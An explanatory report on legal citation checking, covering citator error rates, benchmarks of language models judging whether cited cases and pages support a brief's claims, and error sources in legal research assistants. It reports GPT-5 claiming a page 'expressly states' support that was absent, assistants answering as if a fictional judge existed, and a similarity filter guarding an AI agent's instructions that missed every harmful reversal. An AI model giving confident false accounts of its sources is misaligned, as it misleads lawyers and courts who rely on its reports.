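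Yellow signals are much more common, at 23.2% for Shepard's and 20.3% for KeyCite, and some mean very little. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Editorial Phrases* assigns a yellow "Caution" to a case when a party asks the Texas Supreme Court for more time to file a petition. Lawyers who avoid every yellow case will discard good authority, though some yellow signals do mark real problems.

### Hellyer's test of three citators

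In *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018), Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, tested whether the labels were right. He started with 73 published opinions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued in January 1984. He collected 357 citing relationships that at least one of the three citators had labelled negative, then read the later opinions himself. Filevine, which sells a rival citator, quotes the results at length in its *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026).

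All three citators labeled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15%, and they gave the same type of negative label in 40. By Hellyer's count, Shepard's failed on 33% of the relationships, KeyCite on 38% and BCite on 72%, according to *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026). A citator failed if it missed a relationship, labeled a negative one as positive or neutral, or used the wrong kind of negative label.

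These rates, including the one-third for Shepard's, cover only relationships that at least one of the three citators had labelled negative. Hellyer left out the rest, including many routine citations that all three handle correctly, so the rates make the citators look worse than they are in everyday use. But this also removed any negative treatment that all three had missed, so the study can't show how often that happens. All the cited opinions come from one court in one month, so the rates may differ for state courts or newer cases.

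Many of the failures were probably minor, because it matters little to a lawyer if a citator omits a case that merely distinguished the cited case. Demir and Canbaz reused 239 of Hellyer's case relationships, and "distinguished" was an acceptable label for 132 of them. Only 30 involved a case that a court had reversed, overruled or otherwise invalidated.

Some of the failures were serious, though. The US Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases in the sample. Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, notes that every citator mislabelled at least one of these, and one gave three of the four a label other than overruled. Hellyer traced how one wrong label could lead to others on related cases. BCite did much worse overall, but the ranking is less clear for the most serious errors, which all three made.

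Hellyer showed the results to the three publishers before publication, and he describes and answers their criticisms in the article. Publishers had also replied in print to an earlier comparison, by William Taylor in 2000. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a court "criticised" a case or only "questioned" it, so Hellyer accepted more than one label where several were reasonable. Such disagreements therefore can't explain most of the failures. He also pointed out that the citators present their labels as fact and marked none of these relationships as ambiguous.

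The study is eight years old, and the publishers have had time to correct the errors he found. Yet Filevine and the academics who test AI models still relied on it in 2026, and the newer comparisons come from vendors. John Rizner, who led the development of Filevine's citator, looked up one case, Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel, and counted 28 negative treatments in reported opinions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41%. Rizner told Ambrogi that a firm with either service might be missing opinions, but his figures fit 12 shared opinions, in which case a Lexis subscriber would miss 16 and a Westlaw subscriber only one. This is a single case chosen by a competitor, so it is weak evidence about either product in general.

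Lawyers were therefore relying on imperfect verification tools long before ChatGPT. Niedringhaus had told students, as many professors and judges do, that failing to use a citator could lead to a malpractice claim. Shepard's advertised itself with "Is it good law? Shepardize® and be sure." Kirschenfeld cites anecdotal evidence that lawyers mostly accepted such claims without question. A fair evaluation of a new AI citator would compare its error rate with those of these products, rather than expect it to make no errors.

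### How well AI models read later treatment

A language model could do the editors' reading more cheaply if it labelled cases accurately. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that overruled earlier decisions and asked which decisions each opinion overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all of them for 73% of the 236 items and GPT-5 for 71%. Some answers were incomplete. For example, Payne v. Tennessee overruled both Booth v. Maryland and South Carolina v. Gathers, but one response named only Gathers.

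The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one, which it always had. GPT-5 wrongly answered "no" 55 times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. "Unknown" is the better wrong answer for a lawyer because it gives them a reason to read the opinion. When GPT-5 had to name the overruled decision, it was right for 82% of opinions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882. The early group has just 17 items. Both models date from mid-2025, so newer ones may well do better.

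Demir and Canbaz tested a wider range of treatments. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right one of five broad categories 79.1% of the time, but a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65% on the same data. Gemini missed nine of the 30 invalidated cases. With 16 narrower labels, the best model was GPT-5-mini, at 67.7%. Its error rate of about 32% is close to the 33% Hellyer found for Shepard's, but its task was easier because the researchers had already found the citing case.

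Free Law Project is building a free, open-source citator with language models. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) explains that the Eyecite program locates each mention of an earlier case. The software then sends a model the six sentences before and after the mention. It also tells the model whether the passage comes from the majority, a concurrence or a dissent, since a dissent cannot overrule a precedent. In a first test on about 1,000 Supreme Court records, including 149 overruled opinions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found over 90% of the overrulings. But its precision was no higher than 80%, so at least one warning in five was false. Overrulings are far rarer in ordinary case law than in this sample, so an even larger share of warnings would be false there.

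The project also needed a reliable answer key to grade newer models. *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) reports that 30 volunteer law librarians, lawyers and court clerks were reading cases to build it. At least two people read each case, and a third settles any disagreement. By September 2025 they had analysed over 7,600 citations in Supreme Court opinions, and nearly 4,000 had final labels. The key separates a case's *direct history* (what happened to it on appeal) from its treatment in unrelated cases. It labels citations "Ambiguous" when the experts can't agree, and predictions "Unverifiable" when they lack solid evidence. These labels let the citator mark uncertainty, which Hellyer found the commercial citators did not do. More than 80 volunteers had contributed by November 2026, according to Hicks, but the citator was still in testing.

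Commercial developers disagree about whether they still need editors. The legal AI company Paxton built a citator without them and reported 94% accuracy on 2,400 examples, according to LawSites' *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024). Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'* reports that Legora, a Swedish competitor, announced an "AI-native citator" in September 2026 and is hiring attorney-editors to work on it.

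### Checking one passage instead of the whole case

Filevine began promoting its citator widely in September 2026, alongside a tool for checking briefs. A lawyer highlights the sentences in an opinion that state the rule they want to use. The software then follows the network of later citations and also searches for opinions with similar reasoning, whether or not they cite the case. Language models read the opinions that seem relevant and write a report on each, with a severity rating.

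In the example of the car search and the late witness, a traditional citator would put a red signal on the whole opinion. With passage-level checking, a lawyer who highlights the passage on witnesses should learn that this part is still good law. Passage-level checking also helps with milder signals. WebWire's *Legal AI in 2027*, a LexisNexis statement, gives the example of a ruling that protects defendants' right to a timely appeal. In a later case, the prosecution misses the deadline, so the court distinguishes the ruling, which then gets a caution signal. A defendant who avoided the ruling because of the signal could lose their best authority.

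The similarity search can find conflicts that a list of citations would miss. Rizner's example is a pair of decisions from 1985 and 2005 that contradict each other, although neither cites the other. But a contradiction doesn't mean that one decision has overruled the other. If the two courts sit in different states, each decision may be good law in its own state, so the lawyer still has to work out which one binds the court they are writing for.

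A lawyer who checks one holding in a long opinion could fail to learn that a higher court reversed the case on an unrelated one. Rizner confirmed this when Ambrogi asked, though the severity ratings are meant to explain when a later court discussed the case but not the highlighted issue. Filevine's chief executive, Ryan Anderson, thought that highlighting the full opinion would probably reveal the reversal, but the company had not tested this. Missing the reversal matters even if the highlighted holding is sound, because the lawyer would then cite the case without mentioning it. A lawyer can avoid the problem by also looking up the whole case's direct history, which is usually short.

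Anderson says that Filevine's citator performs as well as the established ones or better, but the evaluation that the company gave Ambrogi covers its brief-checking tool, not the citator. LexisNexis is taking a similar approach with its Point of Law Graph, which maps the specific holding that each later court followed, limited or distinguished. Software makes the connections, and legal experts review the results. In LexisNexis's own testing, adding the graph to its research product raised its experts' scores for the usefulness of answers by about 10 percentage points. The company doesn't say how often the graph labels a holding's later treatment correctly.

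## Checking that a source supports what is said about it

A lawyer can cite a real case that is still good law and still misdescribe it. A support check compares the proposition in the brief with the cited source to find this error. Programs can do this by matching words, scoring similarity, or testing whether the proposition follows from the source, and these methods catch very different errors.

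### What support means

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The reader may have to do some reasoning. In the paper's example, a passage states that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album was released in November 1968. The passage doesn't mention his age, but it supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. The statement also has to be complete. Nobody can check "he was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and which date the writer means, so a checker may need to read several sentences of a brief to work out the full statement.

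A source does not necessarily support a statement just because it covers the same topic or because the statement is true. In Estelle v. Gamble (1976), the US Supreme Court held that prison officials violate the Constitution if they are deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs. If a brief cites Estelle for the statement that prisoners have no right to medical care, the case is on the right topic but contradicts the statement. A brief could also cite Estelle for the statement that a dental cavity may be a serious medical need. That is true in the Second Circuit, but the correct source is Harrison v. Barkley.

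An exact quotation doesn't guarantee support either. Judges often repeat the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and a brief can quote that passage word for word as if it were the court's view. A case can also support the point even when the quotation from it is false, as with the synonym swaps that Liu and colleagues planted in LePhantomCite.

Lawyers grade a source's support for a statement by putting a short signal before the citation. According to the Tarlton Law Library at the University of Texas, the signal shows whether getting from the source to the statement takes an inference. *Bluebook Signals Explained* (Miller, 2026), a guide from Georgetown Law, illustrates the signals with cases on medical care in prisons.

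| Signal | What the writer asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The source directly states the proposition | Estelle, for the rule on deliberate indifference |
| *See* | The source clearly implies it | Estelle, for the statement that proper medical care for prisoners is important |
| *Cf.* | The source supports a similar proposition | A case about a broken arm, for a statement about a broken leg |
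| *But see* | The source clearly implies the opposite | An article arguing that Estelle does little in practice, after a statement that it protects prisoners |
| *Contra* | The source directly states the opposite | A case recognising psychological needs, after a statement that only physical ones count |

A checker that ignores signals would report the last two citations as errors, although the writer has openly said that the source disagrees.

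### Matching quotations

Quotations are the easiest part of a support check because a program only has to search the source for the quoted words, which programmers call string matching. A curly quotation mark or an extra space would make an exact search fail. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of quotations behind clinical claims, therefore puts the quotation and the source in lower case and standardises their punctuation and spacing before comparing them.

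Quotations that omit words are harder to check. *GRACE* (2026), which builds a set of questions and answers on Canadian statutes, found that a language model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied. Lawyers quote statutes this way too, but a simple search would mark the result as fabricated. *GRACE* sorts quotations into six levels, from an exact match down to "unsupported", with a separate level for quotations whose fragments all appear in the statute but not next to each other. *Verifiable by Construction* similarly requires the fragments of a quotation with an ellipsis to appear in their original order, and its program ignores any fragment shorter than ten characters.

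These rules can pass a quotation that reverses the meaning of its source. Suppose an opinion says "The court may not award attorney's fees", and a brief quotes it as "The court may … award attorney's fees". Both fragments are long enough and in the right order, so the quotation passes. To catch this, a checker has to read the words the writer left out.

A checker can also fail to find a quotation that is genuine. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) searched for 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals in the descriptions they were supposed to come from, and found 90% of them. Some of the missing ones were genuine but came from another field of the same database. A legal checker could similarly miss a quotation from a footnote if its copy of the opinion lacked the footnotes.

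### Similarity scores

Most propositions paraphrase the source, so string matching can't check them. One alternative is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. The checker accepts any statement that scores above a fixed threshold.

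The weakness of cosine similarity is that texts can share most of their words and still mean opposite things. Suppose a court holds that "the insurer must compensate the insured within thirty days", and a brief cites it as holding that "the insured must compensate the insurer within thirty days". A simpler measure shows the problem. It divides the number of distinct words that appear in both sentences by the number that appear in either. The score here is 1, the highest possible, even though the brief reverses who must compensate whom.

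| What the brief says | Does the holding support it? | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The insured must compensate the insurer within thirty days | No, the parties are swapped | 1.00 |
| The insurer need not compensate the insured within thirty days | No, the holding is reversed | 0.70 |
| An insurance company has 30 days to pay its policyholder | Yes | 0.06 |

The only correct statement gets the lowest score, and the swapped parties get a perfect one.

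Embeddings are more sophisticated, but they often fail in the same way. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as changing "must" to "may" or "insurer" to "insured". BERTScore, a widely used type of measure, compares texts word by word using embeddings. One version scored identical sentences 1.000, unrelated sentences 0.193, and the edited sentences 0.982. The edits therefore lowered the score by only about 2% of the gap between identical and unrelated sentences. On all seven embedding and BERTScore measures, the drop was at most 4% of that gap.

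In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found the same problem in a working product, a filter meant to stop an AI agent's instructions from changing in meaning. The instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" scored 0.96 for similarity after "withhold" was changed to "administer", and the filter flags only scores below 0.60. All 56 harmful changes that Frias tried scored at least 0.83, so the filter missed every one.

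Embedding models can detect reversals to some extent. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original, the two best models separated them fairly well. Their AUC, the probability that a random paraphrase scores higher than a random reversal, was 0.79 to 0.90 (0.5 is chance). But real paraphrases usually share fewer words with the original than reversals do, and replacing the filter's model with a better one didn't help on new text. Frias tested only ten pairs per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

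Errors that models make on their own seem no easier to detect. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested embedding-based detectors. They raised no false alarms on one set of artificial errors, but on three sets of real model output they wrongly flagged 50%, 88% and 100% of the sound answers.

### Entailment

An entailment check tests whether the statement must be true if the source is. Computer scientists call this task natural language inference, and it has three possible answers. The holding about the insurer *supports* the statement that the insurer has a duty to pay and *contradicts* the statement that payment is optional. If the brief adds that the insured filed the claim in March, the answer is *not found*, because the holding doesn't mention a date.

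Entailment has a direction. A holding that an insurer must always pay within thirty days entails that it must do so after a fire, but a holding about fires doesn't entail the general rule. Cosine similarity gives the same score whichever text comes first, so it can't show whether a holding is broader or narrower than the claim made about it.

In Baral's test, a small model trained for entailment did far better than the similarity measures, with its score changing by 67% of its range on the edits. But it probably did badly when the parties were swapped. Averaged over all 13 measures, scores changed by only 3.5% of the range on the 14 swaps of "insurer" and "insured". If the three entailment measures had each changed by even 20%, the average would have been higher, unless other measures moved the wrong way. Baral also warns that the training data for such models contains many examples of negation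 and of "must" and "may", so the overall result may partly reflect familiar wording. In Frias's test, an entailment model had an AUC of 0.83 on one set of texts and 0.53, close to guessing, on a set written separately.

General language models can now do the same task from a written instruction, and the larger legal studies test these.

### Matching names and relations

Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, tried to catch swapped parties directly. Their system extracts the entities in a text (people, companies, dates, legal provisions) and the relations between them, such as "insurer – must compensate – insured". It does this for the source, the user's question and the AI-written answer, and then calculates two fractions:

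EG = entities in the answer that also appear in the source or question / all entities in the answer

RP = relations in the answer that also appear in the source or question / all relations in the answer

EG stands for entity grounding and RP for relation preservation. A weighted average combines them, with α usually about 0.7:

CFI = α × EG + (1 − α) × RP

If the answer says that the insured must compensate the insurer when the source says the reverse, EG is 1 because both parties appear in the source, but RP is 0 because the relation is reversed. The combined score is 0.7. If the same error is one of ten relations in a longer answer and the other nine are correct, RP is 0.9 and the score rises to 0.97, which would probably pass a threshold. The system also produces a list of unsupported relations, which is therefore more useful to a lawyer than the score.

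The researchers tested the system on 1,100 questions and answers drawn from 25 commercial leases and 25 appellate opinions, with a false version of each correct answer.

| Method | AUC, leases | AUC, court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| HalluGraph | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Entailment model | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The system's advantage over entailment is small for leases and large for opinions. However, many of the false answers replace a party with an outsider, such as "Parkview Realty Inc." for "Westfield Properties LLC", and checking whether the name appears in the source is enough to catch those. The relation score, which is meant to catch swapped parties, reached only 0.65 by itself, compared with 0.87 for the entity score and 0.89 for the two combined.

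The results also depend on the small language model that extracts the relations. It missed entities in convoluted lease clauses, where the AUC fell to 0.85. On a set of short general-knowledge answers with few names, the system did worse than guessing.

### Verma's test on real citations

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested general language models on citations that judges and lawyers had written. Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, took them from two existing collections, one of federal court opinions and one of Supreme Court briefs, and kept only those that directly support a statement of law, about 70% of each collection. The model received the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no specific page. It had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

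Verma created errors by changing a paragraph's citation and leaving the rest of the text unchanged, then tested whether fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could detect them.

| Change to the citation | Caught, court opinions | Caught, briefs |
|---|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited earlier in the same opinion | 74–93% | Not tested |
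| A different page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The models nearly always noticed when the cited case was unrelated. When only the page changed, most missed a large share of the errors, especially in opinions. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page stand out more, but didn't test this. The briefs also had only 145 citations with pincites, compared with 1,074 in the opinions, so the figures for briefs are less certain.

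Three legal analysts checked whether the altered citations were wrong. Each labelled 23 citations per collection without seeing the intended answers. They matched those answers 88% of the time on opinions and 84% on briefs, but one analyst matched only 77% and 70%. The analysts could also read the whole cited case, while the models saw only the cited page. The breakdown of the analysts' work on briefs includes the middle type of error, which Verma says the briefs could not provide. The check supports the labels in general, but it is too small and unclear to establish how many of the pages labelled wrong were truly wrong. An opinion may well make the same point on two pages, and a model would then be right to accept either one.

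Models that caught more errors often flagged more good citations as well. Verma also tried a stricter, "page-grounded" prompt. It told the model to look for quoted words on the page itself, to judge that page and not the case in general, and never to write that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. For court opinions, the results in percentages were:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Good citations flagged | Caught, strict prompt | Flagged, strict prompt |
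|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3 | 7.7 | 62.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 68.8 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but flagged over a third of the good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged one good citation in 25 but missed nearly two thirds of the wrong pages. Catching more wrong pages doesn't always mean flagging more good citations, however. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the wrong pages, up from 48.5% without it, and flagged a slightly smaller share of the good citations.

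Verma concludes that the strict prompt made the models more suspicious of every citation without making them more selective, but the figures suggest that most did become more selective. For 13 of the 14 configurations on opinions, and 11 on briefs, the share of errors caught rose by more than the share of good citations flagged. On opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more of the errors, while its false positive rate rose by one point. The exceptions were all Gemini models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got clearly worse by this measure.

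GPT-5's reasons for accepting wrong pages are more worrying than the misses. In about two thirds of these cases, it claimed that the page contained support that wasn't there. One altered citation pointed to page 2355 of Gross v. FBL Financial Services instead of page 2352. GPT-5 wrote that the text "expressly states" that a plaintiff must prove age was the but-for cause of the employer's action. The Court did hold this, but on page 2352. The model had probably seen the case in training and recalled the holding. A lawyer who read only its explanation would have no reason to open the opinion.

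Most of the altered pincites came with a quotation. In 92% of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so ordinary string matching would have caught the error. A checker should therefore run string matching first and use the model to check paraphrases.

These results are weaker evidence about misrepresented law than the paper suggests. When only the cited page is wrong, the case usually supports the statement elsewhere, so the reader loses time but isn't misled about the law. The middle type of error, a related case that doesn't support the point, is closer to misrepresentation, and the models caught 74% to 93% of those errors.

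### PARCEL and missing support

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested misdescribed cases directly with PARCEL, a benchmark of 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. The claims imitate the explanatory parentheticals that lawyers add to citations, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)".

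The researchers first collected over 700 parentheticals from real briefs and kept 180 as examples of style. A language model read court decisions and wrote up to ten claims that each decision supports, 849 in total. From these it made twice as many claims that the decisions contradict, for instance by reversing the outcome. It also made 849 claims for which the decisions give no evidence. Seven models then read each full decision and labelled the claims as supported, refuted or not found.

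Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 97% accuracy. But it had also extracted the original parentheticals and, from the paper's description, appears to have written the test claims, so it may have had an advantage.

For a lawyer, the most dangerous mistake is calling an unsupported claim supported, which Demir and Canbaz term false entailment. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Contradicted claims accepted as supported | Not-found claims accepted as supported |
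|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 94 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90 | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 4.4 | 48.8 |

Every model accepted claims that were missing from the source more often than claims that the source contradicted. This makes sense, because a single sentence can reveal a contradiction, while a model has to read the whole decision to be sure that something is missing. On average, the models accepted 15.4% of the missing claims and 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Without Llama, the average for missing claims falls to about 10%. Gemini 3 Flash accepted both kinds at nearly the same rate.

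Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. Llama judged 81% of the claims correctly but accepted nearly half of the claims that had no support in the decision.

The models' accuracy also depended on the type of false claim. On average, they correctly labelled 97% of claims that contradicted a condition in the ruling and 96% of reversed outcomes. They did worst, at 72%, on claims that the court had relied on a precedent it never mentioned. A program could catch most of these by searching the decision for the precedent's name.

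### Why the two studies disagree

Gemini 2.5 Flash was run on both tests, so a difference between models can't fully explain the difference in results. It accepted about 10% of PARCEL's unsupported claims and rejected almost none of the supported ones. In Verma's test on opinions, it missed 41% of the wrong pages and flagged 12% of the good citations.

The main reason is that the tests measure different things. PARCEL's false claims don't match anything in the decision. Verma's altered pincites are mostly attached to statements that are true of the case, and the model has to reject these citations because the evidence is on a page other than the one cited. A model that relies on its memory of the case, or on the general topic, will often accept them.

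PARCEL's supported claims also probably follow the court's wording closely, because a model wrote them from the text of the decision. Judges and lawyers summarise more loosely and combine several points in one sentence. Verma assumed that all of the judges' and lawyers' original citations were correct, but some of the flagged ones may have been real mistakes, like the typing errors that GPT-5 found in LePhantomCite's briefs.

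Neither study shows how often a checker would catch a misdescribed holding in a real brief. The 74% to 93% for related but wrong cases is probably the best guide. The highest score on misrepresented content in LePhantomCite, GPT-5's 83%, is in the same range. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may do better.

### Analogies, dicta, dissents and broad holdings

A source can support a legal claim without entailing it. A case about a broken arm supports a point about a broken leg only if the reader accepts that the two injuries are alike in the way that matters. An entailment check should return "not found" for this citation, but a lawyer can properly cite the case with *cf.* Verma's test left out most such citations. It classed those that offer background, comparison or contrary authority as "secondary", and they made up 20% of the citations in the opinions and 27% in the briefs.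 Verma also told the models that an indirect reference generally suggests a citation is not on point. That rule is reasonable for a citation without a signal, but it would often be wrong for one introduced by *see*.

*Dicta* are remarks that a court didn't need to make to decide the case. Later courts may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them. Suppose the court that ruled against the insurer was deciding a claim about a fire, and added that it would expect the same deadline for floods. If a brief says the court "held" that insurers must pay flood claims within thirty days, a checker will find the remark about floods in the opinion, but "held" is wrong because the court wasn't deciding a flood claim. To catch this error, the checker has to work out what the court was deciding. Neither Verma nor Demir and Canbaz tested dicta separately.

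Dissents cause a similar problem because they often discuss the same rule as the majority in the same vocabulary. In one of Verma's examples, the altered page of United States v. Seckinger came from a dissent, and GPT-5 accepted it as support for a rule that the dissent doesn't state, about reading contracts against the party that drafted them. PARCEL includes claims that credit the majority's view to the dissent or the dissent's view to the majority. The seven models got 86% of these claims right on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B each got 77%. A checker could reduce these errors by labelling each part of an opinion before the model reads it, as Free Law Project does for its citator.

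A brief can also state a holding too broadly. PARCEL includes claims that do this by changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", and the models caught nearly all of them. But these claims openly contradict the court's condition. A lawyer is more likely to leave the condition out, which may produce a fair summary or a misleading one. In Miller's guide, a footnote explains that Estelle applies only if officials were deliberately indifferent, but a later example says simply that prisoners are entitled to treatment for serious medical needs. Most lawyers would probably accept the shorter version as background, but the missing condition could decide a case about whether a prison doctor was deliberately indifferent or merely careless.

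Verma also ran a test in which each wrong citation pointed to a case that the correct case had distinguished or criticised. Verma suggests that these errors may be harder to catch than wrong pages, but the models caught 68% to 100% of them, a higher share than for wrong pages in opinions. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about three quarters of the valid citations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged none. Each group had fewer than 40 examples.

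### When competent lawyers would disagree

Legal readers agree about obvious errors but much less about loose paraphrases. Baral reanalysed ratings from five law students who had scored, from 1 to 10, how well simplified versions of 297 insurance clauses kept the legal meaning. For 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Three students gave an average score of 7.6 and the other two 4.3, so the students seem to have applied different standards consistently. Practising lawyers might agree more, and some spread is likely on a ten-point scale, but a checker that matched one of these students would often contradict another.

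Some of a benchmark's "errors" are also open to argument. One PARCEL claim describes an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision identifies that offence only as a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. Demir and Canbaz label the claim "not found" because the description isn't in the decision, and they blame the models for using outside knowledge. They are right under a strict rule, but a New York lawyer would know what the section covers and would probably see nothing wrong with the citation. Rashkin and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the reader choose how confident to be before agreeing that a source supports a statement.

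A single score is a poor way to report this kind of doubt. Baral asked a language model to rate the altered Quebec statutes by the students' method, which deducts one point per error. Clauses whose legal effect had been changed still averaged 6.7 out of 10, because a reversal counted as only one error.

A checker should show the passage it relied on, name the opinion it comes from, and explain in words how the passage differs from the brief's claim. For the Estelle example, it could report, "The case requires deliberate indifference. The brief doesn't mention this." The lawyer can then decide whether the omission matters. The checker should also keep "contradicted" separate from "not found", because a contradiction is a reason to rewrite the sentence, while "not found" may only mean that the support is on another page or has to be inferred. If the answer depends on an analogy or on how broadly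 to read a holding, the checker should report that lawyers could disagree.

### Citations to evidence in the case record

Briefs cite evidence as well as law. A lawyer might write that a driver ran a red light and cite "Smith Dep. 45:12–18", meaning page 45, lines 12 to 18, of the transcript of Smith's sworn testimony before trial. The same techniques apply to these citations, and in some ways the task is easier. The lawyer normally has the full record, so the checker doesn't depend on an incomplete public database. A quotation that isn't in the transcript is probably wrong, unless the transcript is a poor scan.

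When the source is testimony, the checker has to read the question and answer together and notice who is speaking. If a lawyer asks whether the light was red and Smith answers "I don't remember", the words "the light was red" may appear in the transcript even though Smith never said them. String matching would accept a quotation that attributes those words to Smith.

Witnesses also contradict each other. Smith may testify that the light was red and Jones that it was green. A brief that says "the light was red" and cites only Smith presents a disputed claim as fact, while "Smith testified that the light was red" would be fully supported. Checking the cited lines won't reveal the problem, so the checker would also have to search the rest of the record for contrary evidence.

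None of these studies tested citations to testimony. The closest evidence is Noël and colleagues' test on leases, where both HalluGraph and the entailment model did better than on court opinions. Leases state names, amounts and duties explicitly, so that result may not apply to transcripts, where people hesitate, correct themselves and answer only part of a question. Checking a doctor's note against a patient's record raises similar difficulties.

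## Research assistants that cite their own sources

A support check examines a citation that somebody has already written, whereas an AI research assistant supplies citations with its own answers. The product's maker often presents these citations as the reason to trust the answers. These products hallucinate less than a chatbot working from memory, but their answers can still be wrong, and a real citation can make the error harder to notice.

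### Grounding and verification

Grounding means giving a model documents and having it write its answer from them. Verification means testing the finished answer against sources, separately from the process that produced it. The two are easy to confuse because both use real documents.

Fortune (2026) describes grounding as Anthropic's answer to hallucination in the legal tools the company launched in May. Connectors are meant to limit Claude to sources such as Westlaw, CourtListener and a firm's own files. This should make invented cases much rarer, but the model can still select the wrong passage or misread it. Harvey, which sells a competing product, promises drafts in which lawyers can trace every citation to its source and validate it, but they may not do so.

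A check also has to cover more than the documents the assistant retrieved. If the assistant fetches an overruled case and describes it accurately, a second model that compares the answer with that case will approve it. Only a fresh search, for example in a citator, would reveal that the case had been overruled.

### Where errors enter a legal RAG system

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025), a Stanford-led study, tested three commercial research assistants: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. All three list the documents they retrieved. The researchers compared those lists with the answers to work out where the errors probably began.

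Errors can start with the user's question. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned Luther v. Locke, a real decision by a different judge. The search probably matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the model then answered as if Wilgarten existed.

The system next searches its database, by keywords or by similarity of meaning, and may fetch the wrong document. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Another question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit against an airline after a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence, which a lawyer would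 have identified as the legal issue before searching.

A document on the right subject may be out of date. Lexis+ AI described the car-search rule from Arturo D. as good law while citing People v. Lopez, the decision that overruled it. In answer to a test question, it said that the "undue burden" standard applies to abortion laws and cited Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds. The cited passage describes Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A citator check on Reynolds alone would have missed this, because no court has overturned Reynolds and it had a positive Shepard's signal.

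The model then writes the answer and may misread a good source. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Supreme Court in Robers v. United States treated collateral handed to a lender as a return of part of the loan money, but the Court held the opposite. In a case about the online game Second Life, the tool wrote that the court had recognised players' intellectual property, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant.

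Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a red KeyCite flag. If so, a feature meant to keep out bad law removed the citation but left the overruled rule in the text, where readers could not easily check it.

The table gives the share of each product's hallucinated answers in which the researchers saw each cause. An answer can have several causes.

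| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority, including overruled cases | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
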